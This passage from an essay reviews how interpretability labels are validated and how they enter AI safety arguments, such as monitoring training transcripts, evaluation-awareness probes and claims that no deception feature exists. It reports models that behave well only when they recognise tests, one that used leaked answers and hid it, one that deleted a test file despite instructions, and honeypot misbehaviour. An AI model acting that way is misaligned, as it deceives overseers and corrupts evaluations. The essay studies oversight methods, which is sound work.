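Lin and Liu want researchers to state in every paper's abstract whether the claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, researchers should list their assumptions by number and give reasons for believing each one. They should test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss what they could still conclude if the key assumptions failed.

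Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind the IOI circuit: the circuit includes every route by which GPT-2 small does the task, patching doesn't activate other routes, and the logit difference captures what matters about the behaviour. The first is probably false, given how much performance the circuit lost under causal scrubbing. Lin and Liu also fault Wang and colleagues for not engaging with the objection that patching can activate unused routes. This is unfair, since Makelov and colleagues raised that objection a year after Wang and colleagues' paper. But if Wang and colleagues had numbered their assumptions, later researchers would have known which ones to test.

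To find out how common such lists are, one coder searched ten well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found none. The second result is weak evidence because the coders saw only the abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could easily have missed a section in the main text.

The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers offered a performance score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how widespread the problem is. Lin and Liu reply that their position doesn't depend on the counts. They are right, because a causal claim needs its assumptions however many papers leave them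 out.

### Reviewing labels after publication

Most corrections to well-known labels came years after the original papers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes continuous review. It starts from the dispute over networks trained on groups, which took a third paper to resolve. It also notes that useful checks, such as the causal scrubbing result for the IOI circuit, often appear only in forum comments or on social media, where later readers miss them.

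Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers can attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a claim at any time. Each claim would link to its evidence and assumptions. Software could suggest a score for how well supported the claim is, but people would make the final judgement. If an assumption turned out to be false, the score would fall and the claim's followers would get an alert. For example, the claim that middle MLP layers store facts would link to the success of ROME's edits, and it would have lost support once Hase and colleagues showed that edits work almost anywhere. The platform would depend on an active community, which Lan and colleagues say they haven't yet gathered.

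They illustrate an audit with an invented medical case. Researchers study a model that flags possible heart attacks, and they identify its important components by how much each raises the probability of the word "urgent". The auditors instead measure how much each component changes the difference between the scores of "urgent" and "non-urgent", and they find that several of the components have little effect or the opposite effect.

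Suppose "urgent" and "non-urgent" each start with a probability of 20%, and other words share the remaining 60%. If a component raises both to 40%, it doubles the probability of "urgent" without making the model any more likely to choose it over "non-urgent".

### Should a label have to transfer or be unique?

Under all these proposals, researchers would state what evidence supports a label and where the label stops applying. The proposals aren't fully independent, since Quirke also co-wrote the one for continuous review. They differ on which tests a label has to pass.

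Quirke considers transfer the strongest test. Joshi and colleagues mention transfer to other data as one kind of evidence that a steering direction corresponds to something the model itself uses. Lin and Liu don't require any particular experiment. It is probably best to require transfer when a label implies a portable signal, and otherwise to test whatever else the label predicts.

Uniqueness is harder to require. Joshi and colleagues hold that researchers should rule out alternatives before writing "the circuit". Mechanistic Validity asks for at least two search methods with different assumptions if uniqueness is central to the claim. But *Same behavior, different mechanism* points out that while one example can show that a small set of components can do a task, showing that no smaller set can do it requires ruling out every smaller set.

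For a set of three heads in GPT-2 small, a researcher would have to rule out 10,440 sets of one or two heads. For the 26-head IOI circuit, the sets of 25 heads alone number more than 10²⁷. Barez and colleagues add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

If a label were acceptable only when no other component could play the same role, nearly all labels would fail, including accurate ones. For example, "this head copies names" can be true even if ten other heads could do the same. Uniqueness matters when someone wants to use one component's inactivity to infer that a behaviour is absent.

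Mechanistic Validity also says researchers should report coverage, meaning how much of the evidence a label accounts for, before they describe anything as a component's "main role". A coverage figure is useful only if readers know what it is a percentage of. In its copy suppression example, the paper treats the 76.9% as a share of prompts and concludes that the head's behaviour on the other 23.1% is unexplained. The figure is actually the share of the head's *effect* that copy suppression reproduces on web text, so it doesn't imply that the head does something else on 23.1% of prompts.

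Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of copy suppression grades the label as "causally suggestive", close to "mechanistically supported". It particularly praises the finding that ablating the head causes a specific kind of error instead of making the model worse in general. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3*, that higher grade requires evidence that a mechanism is necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour, along with consistent results and reliable measurements. The top grade, described in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5*, also requires a new numerical prediction that proves correct.

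### Would strict standards stop exploration?

A label can lead to useful research even before anyone has tested it properly. Merullo and colleagues could predict the effect of redirecting inhibition heads because earlier researchers had given those heads a name that implied a prediction. If every label had to pass every test before publication, researchers would have fewer ideas to test.

None of the proposals goes that far. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work or make publication harder, and a paper can satisfy it by making weaker claims. Lin and Liu's norm applies only to papers that use causal language. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that the community can revise or drop.

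Eftekharizadeh's procedure is a more practical answer. A researcher divides the data into parts, tries out ideas freely on one part, settles the design, and then runs the final test once on another. Good controls don't have to take much computing time. Quirke estimates that his whole study took 60 to 80 hours on a single A100, a common data-centre chip, plus a little time on a smaller one. Frontier models would require much more.

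A more serious risk is that researchers will treat the standards as a formality. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

### Tools that work under the wrong name

A different objection is that a label needn't be right if the tool built on it works. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) is the fullest statement of this view. In it, the company's interpretability team explains why it has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now prefers to measure progress by "proxy tasks", practical tests on today's models that stand in for a longer-term safety goal.

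Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's internal values, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind team concludes that a partial understanding was enough.

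But the meaning of the 8% figure depends on whether the label is accurate. If the "evaluation awareness" direction also carried some of the model's general caution, subtracting it would have caused some of the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. The DeepMind team describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. Subtracting other directions of the same size, produced by the same fitting procedure but without the named content, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

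Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. For example, the DeepMind team expected classifiers built on a few sparse autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Both sides can cite this result, because a practical test showed that a plausible story about the features was wrong. Lan and colleagues add that "it works" also needs a definition, since a method can steer a model well on one benchmark and fail in use.

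In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of understanding networks fully, partly because he thinks mechanistic understanding helps most when competing hypotheses are hard to tell apart.

The two sides disagree less about evidence than about goals. The DeepMind team accepts falsifiable predictions as a test of understanding. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests. The best evidence for the S-inhibition label is also a successful prediction of this kind.

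The pragmatic view is weakest when researchers can't check a tool's results directly and the label is their only reason to trust them.

### One label, claim by claim

The tests a label needs therefore depend on what someone wants to conclude from it. The table shows this for the "S-inhibition head" label, one of the two that have held up, with claims ordered from least to most demanding.

| Claim | Tests needed | Controls needed | Evidence for the S-inhibition heads |
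|---|---|---|---|
| Their output contains information about the repeated name. | A probe, or altered inputs that change only this information | The same probe trained on scrambled labels | Supported. Wang and colleagues used altered sentences to separate a name signal from a position signal. |
| They matter for the task. | Ablation or patching with more than one replacement value | Random heads from the same layers, and several other tasks | Supported, but heads of this class in GPT-2 medium are also active when the model answers questions about colours. |
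| They steer the name movers away from the subject. | Separate tests of what they read and write, and a prediction about a new intervention | The same intervention on heads without the label | Supported. Redirecting three such heads in GPT-2 medium raised accuracy on the colour questions from 49.6% to 81.5%. |
| They carry a signal that works in other prompts. | Cross-prompt transfer that changes the answer | States from prompts with the same operation or the same answer, and random changes of equal size | Partly supported. Wang and colleagues changed where the name movers attend by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, which is a weaker result than a changed answer. |
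| Steering the name movers is their main job. | Coverage on ordinary text | The coverage of rival descriptions | Not established. Kissane and colleagues estimate that most heads in GPT-2 small have several roles. |
| The model has no other way to avoid the wrong name. | Searches with different methods, and tests of the alternatives they find | Random circuits of the same size | Doubtful. Chen and colleagues found two accurate circuits with only 4.1% of their connections in common. |

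## Which safety arguments rest on role labels, and can the labels bear them?

The S-inhibition label supports some claims much better than others, and such differences matter more when a safety argument depends on a label. AI developers usually publish a major new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. In several cards from 2025 and 2026, Anthropic used labelled features to help judge whether a model's good behaviour was genuine.

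A label can serve three purposes in such an argument, and each requires something different of it:

- **Monitoring:** people use the feature to pick out transcripts to check. It only has to be active when the behaviour occurs, whatever its function.
- **Intervention:** researchers suppress or strengthen the feature and observe how the model's behaviour changes. The change has to come from what the label names, not from something else the feature carries.
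- **Absence:** researchers search for a mechanism, find nothing, and conclude that the model doesn't have it. Their account of the model has to be complete enough that the mechanism couldn't have escaped them.

### Flagging transcripts for review

Anthropic used features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the system card, the features stood for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Software regularly sampled training transcripts, selected those in which a feature was unusually active (at its 99th percentile), grouped them, and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

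A monitor like this can be useful even if its label is often wrong. Suppose 1,000 of a million transcripts contain deception, and a "deception" feature flags 10,000, including 600 of the deceptive ones. The label is wrong about 94% of the flagged transcripts, and the monitor misses 40% of the deception. But reviewers who read the flagged transcripts find deception 60 times as often as they would by reading transcripts at random.

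The developer therefore needs to know whether the monitor beats other detectors, not whether its label is exactly right. The monitor may not beat them. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Safety arguments depend more on labels when people use them to explain what the monitor found. In one incident, an early version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw answers it wasn't supposed to have, then submitted one and disguised having done so. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same online summary, reports that features for "avoiding suspicion" and "strategic manipulation" were active at the time. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its task by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

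If those labels were wrong, the transcript would still show what the model did, but there would be less evidence about why. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* lists features related to concealment and strategic manipulation alongside the incidents. A label like "strategic manipulation" may only describe the texts that activate the feature, but a reader could easily take it as a finding about the model's motives.

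In June 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim about a later model, Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it does something reckless or destructive. A feature can support this claim only if it tracks the model's own assessment of its actions. But a feature that responded to any text about breaking rules would probably also be active in the same transcripts.

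### Two measures of evaluation awareness

Developers especially want to monitor evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Anthropic measured this awareness in Mythos Preview with a probe built from pairs of prompts that described the same situation, only one of which presented it as a test. It also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words.

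After removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, the researchers found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits. In most of these cases, the model's own text didn't mention a test. As a control, they applied the verbalizer to about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside Anthropic and found such signs in only seven, or 0.3%. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to something more common in tests. It may partly respond to high-stakes situations, though, and Anthropic acknowledged that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes real work.

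The probe and the verbalizer agreed only weakly, and Anthropic called the probe somewhat noisy. Both are supposed to detect evaluation awareness, so at least one of them must often be wrong. Anthropic had more confidence in the transcripts that both methods flagged. Relying on agreement is a sensible way to use two imperfect monitors, but it can't reveal the cases that both miss.

Anthropic later adopted a score that also concerns the effect of awareness. An investigator examines each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that the system card offers little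 or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a judge can connect a readout to a choice even if no one has tested whether the model would have chosen differently without that awareness.

### Suppressing "fake or suspicious content"

The most detailed public attempt to measure that effect used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's main example of a partial understanding that was good enough involves the same model. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested the model and couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained its low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

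Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer. They looked for features that became more active between an early stage of post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour as an assistant, and the final version. On one set of honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the feature whose activity increased most was labelled "fake or suspicious content". It responds to false statements and made-up terms, and raises the scores of words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The researchers chose the label by hand after looking at example passages and those words.

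An increase alone doesn't show that a feature is related to evaluation awareness, since the ten features that increased most also included ones for document formatting and for colons in structured data. So the researchers suppressed ten features that seemed related to awareness, along with four directions built from pairs of contrasting prompts. In the main set of honeypots, suppressing any of them reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. The table shows how often the model took misaligned actions, such as deleting incriminating files.

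| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 with awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | 0% | At most 8–9%, mostly 0–5% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing ten randomly chosen features by the same amount caused no misaligned actions. This counts against the idea that any disturbance of that size would cause such actions. The control is weaker for the four directions built from prompts, because the researchers didn't adjust them to the same size.

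Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Both parts of this conclusion depend on the labels.

To claim that awareness explains part of the improvement, Anthropic has to assume that the suppressed directions don't also carry ethical restraint. It couldn't rule out that they do, but considered it less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features' examples don't seem to concern ethics. However, a feature that promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" might also help a model recognise a dishonest request, so suppressing it could make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing.

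One transcript counts against this reading. With the feature suppressed, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy, so it had evidently recognised the problem.

Anthropic's claim that awareness doesn't explain all of the improvement assumes that suppression removed most of the awareness. If the directions capture only some of it, the rest could still be producing good behaviour. On an earlier snapshot of the model, almost every direction reduced spoken awareness to zero, and misbehaviour on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic took the smaller effect on the final model as a sign that its behaviour had genuinely improved. But the awareness features had also become more active by then, so the same suppression may have left more awareness in place.

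The researchers also checked whether the features predict what the model does without any intervention. They took 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot and excluded those in which the model mentioned a test. In the rest, the four features they had noticed because they increased during training predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly. These features seem to affect the model's behavior, but they explain little of why it behaves well in one trial and badly in another.

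Anthropic used a better control, of the kind Eftekharizadeh recommends, in its tests on an early version of Mythos Preview. It built the control directions the same way as the awareness directions, but from irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Suppressing the awareness directions made the model moderately more misaligned, mainly by making it more willing to help with harmful requests. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

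### Finding no deception features

The same Sonnet 4.5 investigation found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed during training. Anthropic cited this as part of its case that the model wasn't strategically deceiving its evaluators, but cautioned that the experiments were "far from airtight".

This search could have missed a deception mechanism. The autoencoder might not have learned a feature for it, or the feature might have received a different label. The mechanism might be in a layer that the researchers didn't study, or might be inactive in the scenarios they used. It might also have been equally active at both stages of training, so that it wouldn't appear in a list of changes. A claim of absence depends most on labels because a single missed feature can make it fail, whereas monitoring or intervention needs only one feature that works.

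Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a deception mechanism. Their search would find the mechanism 40% of the time if it existed, and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it didn't. If they find nothing,

remaining chance of a mechanism = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 6.6%

A clean result barely changes the estimate, whereas a positive result would raise it to 47%. If the search could find 95% of such mechanisms, though, a clean result would lower the estimate to 0.6%. Without knowing the detection rate, a reader can't tell which case applies.

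A case from Mythos Preview's training shows how a search of sparse autoencoder features can miss a model's awareness of a grader. The model deleted a test file despite being told not to modify test files, and it never mentioned grading in its text. The activation verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature.

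That explanation is plausible, especially since the model's instructions mentioned a reward. But *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the online summary, warns that the verbalizer may make things up. Anthropic also didn't test whether awareness of a grader affected what the model did. If the verbalizer was right, anyone who relied only on labelled features would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't thinking about a grader.

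Broader claims of absence appear in Anthropic's risk reports, where interpretability is one of several sources of evidence. In its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says that Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous goals, based on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of early use and external testing. Anthropic had described its use of interpretability more modestly in the model's system card, saying that it "experimented with" these methods as practical tools. In the later risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly says it doesn't believe the model has "dangerous coherent goals".

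### Would two analysts file the same statement?

Labels could also enter safety arguments through regulation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

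None of this wording mentions circuits, but a provider could file a circuit as evidence. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements. The test used GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the kind of ablation, the performance measure and the prompts, using only options from published code. Software then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate it (early, middle or late) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed).

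Of 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a statement. To measure disagreement, Mahale calculated the chance that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

disagreement rate = 1 − (sum of n × (n − 1) over all statements) / (N × (N − 1))

Here n is the number of analyses that produced a particular statement and N is the total number of analyses. If the statement is "early" in five of ten analyses, "late" in three and "middle" in two, the rate is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2) / 90, or 69%. In the real data it was 73.2%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit dominated by early layers, appeared in 41.1% of analyses. The second most common, a sparse circuit dominated by late layers, appeared in 28.5%.

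Mahale proposes a threshold rule for regulators, under which a statement is fit to file if its most common version accounts for at least 100% minus a chosen tolerance of all defensible analyses. Tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% therefore require shares of at least 95%, 90% and 80%. The observed share of 41.1% is below all three. Requiring everyone to use the same performance measure, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. A much simpler statement for people affected by a decision had only two possible versions, but the more common one had a share of 72.9%, which is also below all three thresholds.

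Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits had ten connections, while 27% had 10,000. Mahale therefore removed size from the statements, leaving only the dominant layers, and compared only circuits of equal size. Disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the searches find something real, but 27.1% is still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance.

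That average combines circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which never disagreed with others of their size, and smaller circuits, which disagreed at rates from 34% to 58%. The average was almost the same when the statements also included how widely the circuit is spread.

One possible defence is that the circuits look different but do the same thing, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for a copying task. Mahale checked which sentences each circuit got right and found that two circuits agreed hardly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.015). The smallest circuits may agree so little only because they don't work. They were right about 51% of the time, close to guessing between the two names, and random guesses would also agree only by chance. The largest were right about 95% of the time, so a low kappa for them shows only that their few mistakes were on different sentences.

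I doubt that a competent analyst would report a ten-connection circuit that performs no better than guessing. Leaving out all circuits of that size would raise the most common statement's share from 41.1% to about 61%, by my calculation from Mahale's counts, which is still well below 80%.

The study covers one model, one task and one software library. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but hadn't run it when the paper appeared. The statements also describe where a circuit is, not what its components do. Two analysts could disagree about whether early or late layers dominate and still agree that head 9.9 copies names, so the result is not evidence against any role label. But an analyst filing a role label has to choose components and then make further choices in describing them.

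The threshold rule has two weaknesses. It measures agreement, so a false statement could pass if every analysis made the same mistake. The provider also decides which analyses count as defensible. Mahale would require a citation for each option, but a regulator would still have to check for options the provider left out.

### Imperfect labels among other evidence

The best argument for using imperfect labels is that they can fail in different ways from behavioural tests. A model that recognises a test may behave well throughout it, and a feature or probe might then be the only sign that something is wrong. Some of the conclusions also have support that doesn't involve labels. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic exaggerated the differences between the new model and an older one when choosing each token:

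amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

On the honeypots, raising α made the model say more often, and often sooner, that it was being tested. Even if every feature has the wrong label, this supports the finding that the new model recognises tests more readily. It doesn't show that recognising a test causes good behaviour, so Anthropic still needed the suppression experiments to show that.

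Developers also don't rely only on labels. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the alignment assessment supports only one of the four claims behind the conclusion that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. The other three concern earlier models, deliberately adversarial training and the training of the current models. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

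One reason not to rely on labels is that these sources of evidence aren't independent. Anthropic looked for changed features mostly in the kinds of scenario it also used to test behaviour. Both methods could miss a mechanism that is active only in real use, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that any explanation short enough for people to understand must omit rare cases, where the risks often are. They recommend safety plans that assume mechanistic interpretability won't succeed. They prefer to work with patterns across many neurons, which researchers can detect and adjust without tracing individual mechanisms. Some of Anthropic's awareness directions are close to this approach, since researchers found them by comparing contrasting prompts rather than searching for individual features. But researchers name such a direction after the prompts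 that produced it, and they still have to test whether it also represents something else.

Lan and colleagues argue that people responsible for safety-critical systems can't yet certify interpretability findings. When a feature supposedly represents a concept, they recommend measuring how many real cases of the concept it catches. Developers could apply this to claims that a behaviour is absent by training models with known hidden behaviours and recording how often a separate team finds them using labelled features. The detection rate would apply only to behaviours like the planted ones, but it would help readers interpret a search that finds nothing.

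Until developers publish such rates, it makes sense to treat labels differently depending on whether they are used to question evidence of a model's safety or to justify releasing it. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the labels mainly gave Anthropic a reason to trust its own tests less. If those labels are wrong, the result is some unnecessary caution and further testing. If a developer releases a model because it found no "deception" feature, and the search missed one, the model's users bear the consequences.
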